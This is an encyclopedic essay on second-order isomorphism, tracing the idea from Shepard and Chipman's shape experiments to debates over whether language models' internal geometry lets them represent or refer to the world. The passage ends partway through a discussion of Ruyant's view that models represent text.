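# Second-order isomorphism and the structure language models inherit from human descriptions

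## Resemblance between systems of relations, from Shepard and Chipman to language models

Second-order isomorphism is a match between the relations among a set of internal states, in a mind or a machine, and the relations among the external things those states concern. No individual state has to resemble its object. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named the idea in 1970. Researchers first used it to study mental images, then in neuroscience and, more recently, in work on language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text. A model trained on text alone learns about cities, colours and centuries only from what people wrote about them, yet the relations among its internal states can come to resemble the relations among the things themselves. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that resemblance is enough for the model to represent those things, and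 about whether its words refer to them.

In *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations*, Shepard and Chipman paired fifteen US states in all 105 possible ways and asked people how similar the two shapes in each pair were. Participants judged the pairs once from the names alone, so they had to recall the shapes, and once while looking at the outlines. The two sets of judgments were nearly the same, and both followed identifiable features of the states' shapes on the map.

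To explain such a result, Shepard and Chipman thought, the internal representation of a square has only to be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. "The internal representation for a square need not itself be square," they wrote. They saw no need for a first-order likeness, which is a resemblance between one state and its one object. On that account people carry small pictures in their heads, and the internal state for Colorado is itself more or less rectangular. First-order likeness also explains less than it seems to, because something would still have to recognise the rectangle in the head as a rectangle. *Renewing the respect for similarity* says that it "merely postpones the problem".

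The outlines shown to participants were themselves maps. Participants had learned the shapes of states like Oregon from atlases and classroom maps, not by walking around them, and the outlines were drawings of the same kind, with a cartographer's choice of projection built in. Montana's northern border, for example, follows a line of latitude, which is straight on some maps and slightly curved on others. The experiment therefore compared people's memory of human-made descriptions with another human-made description.

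Shepard and Chipman's study compared two sets of judgments, so strictly it did not compare anything inside the head with anything outside it. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes Shepard's later wording, in which the relations among imagined objects mirror "to some degree" the relations among the same objects as perceived. Relating the judgments to the objects themselves requires measuring the objects independently. An earlier study, *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes*, partly did this by recovering the dimensions behind people's similarity judgments and relating them to physical measurements of the shapes.

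Psychologists soon argued over how much such judgments reveal. Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that a close match between internal and external changes in Shepard's experiments on imagined rotation does not show that the internal states are laid out in space as the objects are, a limit Shepard also recognised. Anderson (1978) went further in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, showing that wide classes of different internal formats predict exactly the same behaviour. A person might store a chess position as picture fragments with verbal tags or as a list of abstract propositions, and would give the same answers either way if suitable processes worked on each store. Anderson concluded that behaviour could not settle which format people use without decisive physiological data.

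Researchers with access to a language model have the equivalent of those data, since they can read every number inside it. As Anderson also argued, though, nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without saying what processes operate on it, and that is just as true for language models.

### Structure, and how a mapping can preserve it

A structure is a set of things together with the pattern of relations that hold among them. The things are the relata. Take four cities, Lisbon, Madrid, Rome and Athens, and the relation "lies no further east than". Now number the cities 1 to 4 from west to east. The relation holds between two cities exactly when "is no greater than" holds between their numbers, so the numbers have the same structure as the cities, although a number is nothing like a city. This is an isomorphism. In general, a mapping *f* from a set *A* with relation *R* to a set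 *B* with relation *S* is an isomorphism when it pairs the members of the two sets one to one, leaving none over, and

*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)), for all *a* and *b* in *A*.

A homomorphism needs only the "only if" half, meaning that wherever *R* holds between two things, *S* holds between their images. It may also give different things the same image. For example, mapping the four cities to their standard clock times puts Lisbon on Greenwich time, Madrid and Rome one hour ahead, and Athens two hours ahead. The clock never moves back as one goes east through these cities, so the mapping preserves the order. But Madrid and Rome have the same time, so nobody could tell from the clocks alone which is further west.

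Real cases rarely meet even this standard, so researchers accept an approximate correspondence, which preserves most of the relations or preserves them with some error. Suppose a model's internal points for the four cities lie on a line at positions 0, 2, 5 and 9. The table compares the distances between these invented points with the distances on the ground.

| Pair | Kilometres (approx.) | Rank | Internal distance | Rank |
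|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon–Madrid | 500 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rome–Athens | 1,050 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Madrid–Rome | 1,360 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Lisbon–Rome | 1,860 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Madrid–Athens | 2,370 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Lisbon–Athens | 2,850 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

One neighbouring pair of ranks has changed places and the rest agree. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. With *n* pairs and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair, it is

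ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure sounds impressive until one tries a wrong assignment. Turn the line end for end, so that Athens takes Lisbon's point and Rome takes Madrid's, and the correlation is still 0.77. A high score therefore means little without a baseline from mismatched labels.

Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, later applied the idea to vision. Edelman argued that a visual system needs to represent how similar objects are to one another, but does not need to rebuild the geometry of each one. In this proposal, a small number of modules are each tuned to one reference shape and respond more strongly the closer a new shape is to it. The set of responses then fixes where the new shape lies, much as bearings to several landmarks fix a position on a map. A cow the system has never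 seen might excite the sheep module strongly and the car module hardly at all.

Edelman also ranked such mappings by how faithful they are. At minimum, a mapping must send different objects to different internal points, but that alone gives no basis for treating a new case like an old one. A better mapping preserves each object's nearest neighbour, and the best preserves the rank order of all distances. Over a whole space, the only one-to-one mappings that do this are uniform rescalings combined with rotations or reflections. A system that learns from noisy input will hardly ever achieve that everywhere, so in most of the literature that descends from Shepard and Chipman, "isomorphism" loosely describes a partial match.

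### From word use to geometry

Edelman's modules respond to light from the objects. A text-trained model, whose inputs, outputs and training data are text alone, has to acquire its geometry some other way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the procedure. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position in a training text it computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones before:

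P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁).

Training compares these probabilities with the token the writer used and slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights to make that token more probable in that context. Training repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words.

The model first represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. This vector starts out the same in every context. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" after "river" ends up at a different point from "bank" after "savings". The last layers turn the result into a prediction.

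Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, even though this procedure makes no reference to meaning, because words that occur in similar contexts call for similar predictions. "Lisbon" and "Madrid" both appear before "airport" and after "the mayor of", and a model with a limited number of weights does better to give them similar vectors and process them in the same way than to learn each word's uses separately. Where two words are used differently, their vectors have to differ too. To continue "The flight from Lisbon to Madrid takes about" well, and the same sentence with Athens in it, a model needs something that varies with the distance between the cities. It could memorise each route, but for the many pairs that writers seldom mention together, an internal arrangement that yields the distances is a more compact solution, which is some reason to expect training to find one. The model's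 representation geometry is the resulting pattern of distances and directions among the vectors.

Researchers compare geometries mainly in two ways. The first, representational similarity analysis, is a statistical version of Shepard and Chipman's idea that neuroscientists developed for brain recordings. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the steps. The researcher records the pattern of activity that each item evokes, measures how dissimilar every pair of patterns is, and enters the results in a matrix with one row and one column per item. A second matrix comes from another brain, a computer model, people's ratings or physical measurements of the items. The researcher then correlates the two matrices, often by rank, and shuffles the item labels many times to see what correlation chance alone would produce.

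Researchers don't have to match neurons in one system to units in the other, because the comparison uses only the distances within each system. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* offers the analogy of comparing the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could still be similar even though the cities differ enormously in area. Researchers do need to know which item in one matrix corresponds to which item in the other. In most experiments they already know this, since the same pictures or words produce both matrices.

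Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, applied the method to language models. In one test, they asked whether a model arranges words for states of water, such as "ice", "slush" and "boiling water", in the same pattern as temperatures in degrees. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and built a vector for each concept from texts that express it, keeping numerical temperatures out of the water texts and water words out of the temperature texts. Within each domain, they took the steps from colder concepts to warmer ones, such as from icy water to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C, and made a matrix of how similar each step was to every other. With 18 water words and 49 steps, the rank correlation between the two matrices was 0.62. Shuffled labels gave 0.31 on average, and 95 per cent of the shuffles fell below about 0.41.

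The average for shuffled labels is well above zero because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the labels, a problem that the reversed line of cities illustrated. Against that baseline, 0.62 is a real but partial match. The match is also second-order, meaning that it lies in how the steps are arranged, because a water step and its numerical counterpart pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction. Cowley and colleagues also looked for smaller features that the two domains might share, and found none in common among the twenty strongest for "boiling water" and "100 °C".

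However, both matrices came from inside one model. The result has the same form as Shepard and Chipman's, where similarities among imagined shapes matched those among perceived ones, and it doesn't show how either domain relates to actual water. The only link to temperature outside the model was the list of nominal values (−10 °C for ice, 105 °C for steam) that the experimenters used to pair the steps.

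The second common tool, the linear probe, relates a model's vectors directly to facts about the world. Suppose *h* is the vector a model produces on reading the name of a city. The researcher fits a matrix *W* and a constant *b* on some cities so that *W h* + *b* comes close to each city's latitude and longitude, then tests them on other cities. This test is essential because if the vector has two thousand entries and the list has fifty cities, a linear formula can generally fit any coordinates, including random ones. Cowley and colleagues preferred a method with nothing to fit because fitted mappings in spaces of many dimensions can indicate structure that is not there.

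Probes and similarity analysis can give different results for the same model and both be correct. A probe can use a few directions in which city vectors vary with location and ignore the rest. A plain similarity matrix compares whole vectors, so if most of the variation among them reflects language, fame or football, the distances may look nothing like a map even though a probe recovers the map well. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note a related limit of the classifiers that neuroscientists use to decode brain activity. Two classes of item can be separable under many different geometries, so successful decoding is little evidence of the overall arrangement.

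Neither tool shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. Millière and Buckner argue that decoding establishes that information is present, but only intervention establishes that the model relies on it. In their example, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and its verbs stopped agreeing with their subjects. An equivalent test for geography would shift the model's internal position for a city and check whether its answers about flights and neighbours changed to match.

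### The chain from world to text to model

A probe that recovers latitudes compares the two ends of a process that has a middle. Between the cities and the model stand the describers, the people whose writing makes up the training text:

world → descriptions → model.

Edelman's account of vision also ran through several mappings, from an object's shape to its geometry, to an image on the retina, to internal measurements and finally to a compact code. The early steps in that account are physical, and light reflects from an object in the same way whether or not anyone is interested in it. In the chain through text, the first step depends on people to describe the world, and they look, measure, copy from one another, leave out what everybody knows and keep returning to what interests them.

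Human writing contains relations in two forms, which can differ. Writers state some relations, as when a guidebook gives the distance from Lisbon to Madrid. They also produce patterns of use without meaning to, such as how often two cities appear in the same paragraph, and those patterns depend as much on trade, war and sport as on distance. A model trained to predict the next token learns from patterns of use, so stated relations affect it only by making some continuations more probable than others.

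Few of the leading systems of 2026 are strictly text-trained, because most also take in images and act through tools. The question therefore concerns models that learn from text alone and the large part of other models' learning that comes from text. A model may have processed thousands of photographs of Lisbon, for example, but it learns the order of the Portuguese kings almost entirely from what people have written.

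Exact homomorphisms can be chained without loss. If the descriptions preserve a relation among the cities, and the model preserves the corresponding relation among the descriptions, then the model preserves the relation among the cities. Approximate correspondences come with no such guarantee, because errors at the second step may add to errors at the first. The steps from world to text and from text to model are both approximate, so the guarantee does not extend to language models.

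Even if a language model inherits enough structure from human descriptions, it remains to be shown that this gives its states content, meaning that they are about something in a way that determines when they are accurate. Millière and Buckner point out that structural correspondences are everywhere and easy to find, a worry that goes back to Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell. Most theories of content therefore require something more, such as a causal link to the thing represented or a role in the system's success, and they require that a representation can be wrong.

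The possibility of error also raises a difficulty specific to models of text. Many seventeenth-century European maps showed California as an island. A model trained only on the geography books of that period would probably arrange its internal states as if water separated California from the mainland. One could call this a false representation of California or a true representation of what the books described. We can't choose between these descriptions from the correspondence alone, because the model's states match the books well but the coast poorly. If something else can settle the question, it is probably the history that connects the model to California, but that history runs through the same books.

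## The view that the world's structure passes through text into the model

The most optimistic of the five main views holds that the world's structure passes into writing and from writing into the model, and that a model with enough of that structure represents the world.

Philosophy Bear (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gave an early informal statement of this view in an essay drafted in 2019, soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Philosophy Bear had assumed that a computer would need something like sight and hearing to answer varied questions about the world. Then a program scored 90 per cent on the questions without diagrams in a New York eighth-grade science exam. Philosophy Bear explained this by arguing that relations between words match relations between things, and that "models are transitive", meaning that a model of a model of something is itself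 a model of that thing. A good enough statistical model of language would therefore be an implicit model of the world.

The word "models" is ambiguous here. It can mean that one thing has the structure of another, or that it represents the other, and only sharing a structure reliably carries over from one step to the next. A library's catalogue entry represents a map, and the map represents a coast, but the entry gives a publisher and a sheet size and represents no coast at all. The argument is therefore at its strongest when it claims transitivity for structure alone and reaches representation by a separate step:

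1. Patterns in people's use of words mirror relations among things in the world.
2. Relations among a text-trained model's internal states mirror those patterns of use.
3. If one set of relations mirrors a second, and the second mirrors a third, then the first mirrors the third.
4. A system whose internal states mirror the relations among certain things represents those things.

A text-trained model therefore represents the things people write about. Here, "mirror" means to correspond in structure, exactly or approximately.

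Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and they could hold for cities but fail for smells. Premise 3 is a matter of logic if the correspondences are exact and both steps preserve the same relations. A model that learned only how often writers mention two cities together, which may depend on trade, would reflect language use but not the distances between cities. If the correspondences are approximate, premise 3 also depends on the size of the errors, so it is partly empirical. Premise 4 is philosophical, because two people could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether matching structure is enough for its states to be about anything.

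### How well language mirrors the world

Philosophy Bear's best example is chess. The blogger Scott Alexander had reported training GPT-2 on games in standard notation, where "1. Nf3 d5" means that White moves a knight to f3 and Black answers with a pawn to d5. The rules of chess act as a grammar for this notation because they determine which moves can come next. Since every game starts from the same position, the list of moves also determines where each piece stands. A program that reliably continues such lists with legal moves needs something inside it that varies with the position, unless it has memorised the games.

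Li and colleagues later tested this properly on a simpler board game, Othello. They trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, then fitted probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*).

Games are unusually favourable because a score sheet records every move and players seldom have a reason to falsify it. Ordinary writing leaves most things out and contains plenty of mistakes. Philosophy Bear concedes that, strictly, only the patterns in true sentences mirror the world, but replies that most of what people say is at least roughly true. However, a model learns from how often things are written, and common sentences can give a poor picture of the world even if they are all true. Another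 LessWrong writer, Dragon God, points out that "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles", which supports premise 1. Yet people hardly ever write that dogs have livers, and newspapers report a dog that bites a postman but not the thousands that don't. Premise 1 therefore depends on subtler patterns than how often a claim appears.

Grammar supplies some of the regularities that carry the world's structure into text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point to diagrammatic iconicity, a resemblance between the arrangement of words and the arrangement of what they describe. People usually narrate events in the order in which they happened, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for closely related things tend to stand close together in a sentence. These regularities don't require every sentence to be true, since liars follow the same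 conventions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also considered whether training gives a model approximate mappings onto domains such as colour and space. They thought homomorphism more plausible than isomorphism and took the evidence for such mappings seriously, but they rejected premise 4. They argued that mappings are so easy to find that one can contribute to reference only if suitable causal and historical relations accompany it. They allowed a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", which don't name anything in the world and whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

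The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about a thing through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Having the right geometry is not a separate condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière still support premise 1, writing in a blog post on the final version that text "bears the world's imprint". Neither the earlier version nor the published one supports the full transitivity argument.

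### Søgaard's reply to the octopus

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard goes further towards premise 4. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), he separates two parts of meaning. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to each other; for example, buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how expressions relate to what they are about. Many defenders of language models claim only that the models have inferential semantics.

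Søgaard had claimed both in 2023, in a reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They had imagined an octopus that learns to predict the messages in an undersea cable without ever seeing what the messages describe, and concluded that it could not know what "coconut" refers to. Søgaard argued that it probably could find out from the messages alone.

The reply depends on second-order similarity. People everywhere live in much the same world and talk about it, so a model's word vectors should form a similar arrangement whichever language it learns. That arrangement should also resemble the ones that a vision system learns from photographs, or that psychologists find in people's perception. If the arrangement of words is enough like an arrangement of things, and irregular enough, there will be only one good way to align the two. That alignment pairs each word with a thing, even though nobody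 has pointed at the thing and said the word.

Søgaard illustrated this with a radio receiver that is tuned to a talk station and fitted with a language model and a single-pixel camera. The model learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and that "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. After years of broadcasts, its internal arrangement of colour words nearly matches the arrangement of colours as people see them. The camera supplies a second arrangement, of pixel values. By matching the two arrangements, the radio can identify which pixel values "turquoise" covers without any labelled examples.

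Whether the match is unique depends on the shape. The four invented points used earlier for Lisbon, Madrid, Rome and Athens lay at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line. All six distances between them differ, so of the 24 ways to assign the four names to an exact copy of the line, only one preserves every distance. If the last point is at 7 instead of 9, the distances are the same read from either end, so two assignments fit perfectly, and one of them swaps Lisbon with Athens. Søgaard excluded the case in which colour terms are equally spaced on a sphere, but any symmetrical arrangement permits more than one perfect match.

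Unlike a text-trained model, the radio also has a camera, which provides the second arrangement. Without it, there would be nothing to match the words to. Søgaard therefore calls the model's referential semantics "latent". The model's states contain enough to determine what its words refer to, and anyone with a suitable second arrangement could recover it. Søgaard's 2023 experiment aligned a language model with a vision model, although it started from a few given pairs of words and images.

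Being recoverable in this way probably does not amount to referring. Clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete recorded flocks of sheep in a script called Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952, some three thousand years later. The tablets would have been about sheep even if nobody had deciphered them, because the scribes used the signs to record sheep. Patterns in the tablets helped Ventris discover what the signs meant, but did not give the signs their meaning. Similarly, a successful alignment is strong evidence that a model's geometry matches something outside it, which supports the first three premises but gives no further support to premise 4.

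### Weak and strong reference

In the 2025 paper, Søgaard distinguishes weak from strong referential semantics and claims evidence only for the weak kind. The weak kind is reference to some representation of the world, such as the world as people perceive it or as a vision model encodes it. The strong kind is reference to the world itself. Søgaard draws on Kant's contrast between the world *für uns*, as it is for us, and the world *an sich*, as it is in itself.

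Søgaard argues that language models must learn more than relations among expressions, because otherwise programs could not match the vectors of English words with those of German words without starting from a list of translations. But both sets of vectors come from text, so a critic can reply that English and German speakers use their words in similar patterns, which may still concern only relations among words. Matches with images or with measurements of perception are better evidence, since these do not come from text. The definition of weak reference would be more useful if it specified which representations count.

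The distinction also answers the charge that it is a double standard to require a model to reach the world *an sich* before crediting it with reference, since people have access to the world only through their senses and concepts. People know Lisbon through perceptions and descriptions, but their word "Lisbon" refers to the city, not to a perception or a description. So weak referential semantics does not give the optimist the argument's full conclusion, which was about the things people write about. Søgaard now also credits models with reference through their place in chains of communication.

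### What many people put into language

Premise 1 would be more secure if something explained how language comes to mirror the world at all. In 2024 the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi proposed the collective predictive coding hypothesis. Predictive coding is a theory on which a brain learns about the causes of its sensations by trying to predict them. Taniguchi extended the idea to whole groups. Many people, each with a body and a limited view, together settle on a shared language that helps to account for what all of them sense. If *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ are the observations of *n* people and *w* stands for their shared words, the group behaves as if it were drawing *w* from

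P(*w* | *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ),

although no one has access to anybody else's observations.

The formal version of this process is a naming game. Two people look at the same bird. The speaker calls it a raven, and the listener has so far called it a crow. The listener adopts the speaker's word with probability

min(1, P(*z* | raven) / P(*z* | crow)),

where *z* is the listener's own internal impression of the bird. If the listener's experience makes that impression at least as likely for a raven, the listener always switches. If it is half as likely, the listener switches half the time. Over many rounds, with the players exchanging roles, this amounts to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard procedure for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The names come to reflect what both players have seen, although they have exchanged only words.

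According to Taniguchi, a language model has no senses but trains on text that draws on what many people have sensed. That text could include structure that no single describer knows. For example, nobody has travelled between every pair of cities in an atlas, yet the atlas is consistent with millions of travel reports.

However, the mathematics applies to agents naming something they are both attending to, which is very different from writing tax law, novels or arguments on the internet. The hypothesis also implies that language encodes the world as it affects human bodies. Violet and red light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people see them as similar colours, with purple between them. If the use of colour words places violet and red close together, it reflects human vision rather than wavelength. Premise 1 is more plausible for the world as people experience it than for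 the world as physics describes it, which fits Søgaard's retreat to weak reference.

### Why a human intermediary might not matter

Premise 4 requires only that the match exists, however it came about. For someone who accepts this premise, a model's internal map resembles Europe because the model learned from people's descriptions of it, and that resemblance counts for as much as one acquired by travelling.

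Defenders of the view can add that people normally learn about the world through intermediaries. A person sees a tree through reflected light, a retinal image and signals in the optic nerve. A seismologist studies the layers of the Earth through traces on a screen, but the subject of study is still the Earth. These intermediaries are selective too, since eyes miss most wavelengths and a seismometer records only movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony, diagrams, instruments and books, though they acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on such sources is a substantial difference.

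These comparisons show that a system can represent things through an intermediary, but they give less support to premise 4. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it. Someone might believe that uranium is a glowing green liquid, lighter than water, that miners pump from wells. Hardly any of the relations in that person's conception match those of uranium, yet the beliefs are still about uranium, though false. Something other than matching structure seems to determine what they are about, and the obvious candidate is the person's connection to uranium through other speakers.

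Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a case that better isolates premise 4. Suppose an engineer fills a new model with random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The new model has never processed any text. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that its states refer to anything, because the states have no causal link to the world and no history that gives them a function. Premise 4 as stated implies that these states represent everything the trained model's states do. A defender could accept that result, or could require that the structure really has passed from the world into the model. The second option is more plausible and fits the spirit of the view better, but it makes history part of what gives the states their content.

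Goldstein and Levinstein defend representation in language models without premise 4. They treat mirroring as one of five conditions found in philosophical theories of representation. The other four are that internal states carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning and arise through selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five, so their case does not need mirroring to be sufficient by itself.

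Most of the disagreement from the four rival views concerns premise 4. On the view that the model represents only the descriptions, its states are about text however well they match the world, because the model received only text and was tested only on text in training. On the view that text gives knowledge of relations but not of the things related, premise 4 holds only in a restricted form, because mirroring is enough to represent a pattern of relations but not to tell us which things stand in them. If a correspondence represents only what a system uses it for, premise 4 is missing a condition, since a perfect map that plays no part in the model's answers would represent nothing. Those who think that reference passes down chains of human users also reject premise 4, and they don't need the other three premises, because on their view a model with a very inaccurate internal map of Portugal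 can still refer to Lisbon. Premise 3 faces a separate doubt about accumulating errors, which could defeat the argument for badly described parts of the world but not for chess.

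## The view that the model represents only the descriptions

Some critics of premise 4 think that a text-trained model's internal states are about text, or about what people say, and match the world only because people's descriptions do. Similarly, a recording of a violin sonata is a recording of the music and not of the player's bow, even though it matches the bow's movements in great detail because the bow made the sound.

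On the narrower version of this view, the states are about the training text itself, such as how often "Lisbon" comes before "airport". On the broader version, they are about what people say or would say, including sentences that nobody has written yet. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, starts from the assumption that networks can come to represent their training data or more general features of it, which covers both versions. The broader version is more plausible, since models can continue sentences that were not in their training data. But it is harder to distinguish from the view that the states represent the world, because one general feature of geography books is that they agree on where Lisbon is.

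### What the octopus story assumes

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is the octopus thought experiment that Søgaard was answering. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, who are stuck on separate islands and message each other by telegraph. An octopus, O, listens in on the undersea cable. Once O can predict B's replies accurately, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

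O handles small talk well because it requires little more than coherent text. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and can only draw on B's replies to similar messages, so it answers, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O cannot give a useful answer.

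The story depends on a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

which pairs expressions *e* in *E* with the communicative intents *i* in *I* that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*, and the intents concern something outside language. O receives only members of *E*. Bender and Koller then assume that no quantity of expressions contains enough evidence to recover the pairing, and most of the argument rests on this. Søgaard denied it, on the ground that the pattern of messages might fit the world in only one good way.

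They also assume a demanding test for knowing what a word means. They argue that O has not learned what "coconut" means because it could not pick out a coconut from a set of physical objects. But most people would fail the same test for enriched uranium, and they can still think about it. Failing the test shows that O lacks a useful ability, but not that its states are about telegraph messages.

The conclusion covers only systems that learn from form alone. When colleagues pointed out that public computer code includes tests pairing a program's inputs with its correct outputs, Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. They said something similar about reading exercises with labelled answers. By the same reasoning, the argument probably doesn't cover a model that developers train further on people's ratings of its answers.

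Bender and Koller also made a prediction about behaviour. People keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, and its language would eventually diverge from that of someone who understood. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models, including some trained only on text, give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The prediction has therefore held up poorly, but it remains an open question what the model's states are about, because an octopus that gave excellent advice might still be responding only to patterns in messages.

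### A painting of a photograph

A more general argument for the view comes from the philosophy of art. In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman argued against the idea that a picture represents whatever it resembles. Everything resembles itself, but a portrait does not normally represent itself. Resemblance is also symmetric, so if a portrait resembles a duke, the duke resembles the portrait, yet the duke does not represent it. Identical twins resemble each other closely, but neither is a picture of the other. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on the book, also reports Goodman's point that a painting resembles other paintings more than it resembles anything it depicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), Goodman held that the core of representation is denotation, the relation between a label and what it labels.

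Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, extended the criticism to isomorphism and to scientific models. Isomorphism is reflexive and symmetric too, because one can map a structure to itself and reverse any isomorphism. It is also transitive, because one can apply two isomorphisms in a row. Representation need not be transitive, as the library's catalogue entry showed. Suárez gives a similar case in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*. An engineer's graph represents the Forth Rail Bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the graph does not represent Edinburgh.

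The complaint about symmetry has little force against anyone who claims only that a language model's states are a homomorphic image of the world, because a homomorphism need not run in both directions. Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, notes that Andreas Bartels defended a homomorphism account partly for this reason. But homomorphisms are still transitive, and the optimist's argument relies on transitivity.

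Suppose a painter works from an old photograph of a woman in a red dress. The photograph has faded, so the dress looks orange, and the painter copies it exactly. The spacing of the woman's eyes, nose and mouth is preserved in the photograph and again on the canvas, so the canvas corresponds to both the woman and the photograph. What it represents depends on whether the painter was making a portrait of the woman or a still life of the faded photograph. The orange dress is a mistake in the portrait but correct in the still life. Two identical canvases, which resemble all the same things, could therefore differ in what would make them accurate.

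Defenders of the text-only view can say that training a language model resembles painting the still life. During training, a prediction counts as an error when it differs from what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right. If a guidebook gives the wrong year for an earthquake, training on it pushes the model towards the wrong year.

The logical argument defeats premise 4 by showing that a model can share the world's structure without representing the world. But it does not show that the model represents only the text, which the text-only view requires. Suárez says that representation is non-transitive, meaning that a representation of a representation sometimes fails to represent the original object, but does not argue that it always fails. A still life of a photograph of somebody's grandmother may well be a picture of the grandmother too. Poznic adds that similarity can be insufficient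 for representation and still be necessary, so a matching structure could be one of several requirements.

Paintings and graphs also have users. In Suárez's positive account, a source represents a target only if its "representational force" points to the target and it allows informed people to draw specific inferences about the target. People's intended uses establish that force. Except for the occasional researcher with a probe, nobody uses a model's internal states in that way, so something other than a user's intentions has to determine what those states represent.

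### Information along a chain

Fred Dretske's work on information seems to count against the text-only view. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C. He called this the Xerox principle, because a photocopy of a photocopy can carry the same information as the original. If certain features of a text carry information about cities, and a model's states carry the information that the text has those features, then the states carry information about cities.

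Dretske could hold this because of a strict definition. Given fixed background conditions, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so, given the signal, is 1. Certainty carries over:

if P(B | A) = 1 and P(C | B) = 1, then P(C | A) = 1.

Setting aside cases of zero probability, A never occurs without B and B never occurs without C, so A never occurs without C. The principle fails if the required probability is anything less than 1. Suppose 99 per cent were enough, each copy of a manuscript preserved a certain reading with that probability, and no copyist ever restored a lost reading. The first copy would carry information about the original, and the second would carry information about the first. But the second would preserve the original reading with a probability of only about 98 per cent, which is too low to meet the threshold. By the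 sixty-ninth copy, the probability would be below one half.

Losses can be much worse when the errors at the two steps fall on the same cases. Suppose books attribute a thousand quotations to Churchill and 900 of the attributions are correct. A model has an internal state that occurs for a hundred quotations, of which the books attribute ninety to Churchill. Each link is 90 per cent reliable. But the state may respond to polished one-liners, which are just the sort of thing that people invent and pin on Churchill. All ninety could then be among the hundred false attributions, and if the other ten aren't Churchill's either, the state never goes with a genuine quotation. (How much of a whole structure survives two approximate steps is a related but separate calculation.)

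Writers make mistakes, tell lies and write novels, so text as a whole falls far short of Dretske's standard, though it may come close on particular subjects. For example, thousands of independent writers place Lisbon on the Atlantic coast, and there is no reason to expect a model's errors to coincide with theirs. In such cases, it would be strange to deny that the model's states carry information about the city in some looser, probabilistic sense.

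This admission is compatible with the text-only view, because carrying information about something is not the same as representing it. When a doorbell rings, the sound carries information about the current in the wire, the button and probably a visitor, so carrying information cannot determine which of these the sound represents. Representations can also be false, whereas on Dretske's definition a signal cannot carry false information. Dretske later tied representation to what a state has the function of indicating. For a language model, this raises the question of what function training gave its states, as in the examples of the portrait and the still life.

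### Text as the thing represented

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model's target, the thing it represents, is linguistic. Ruyant holds that norms of appropriate use determine what a map or a scientific model represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone misuses it to get around Brussels. Ruyant then asks what the norms are for a language model that receives "Venus is a" and produces "planet". The output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word, and Ruyant argues that it stands for the word.

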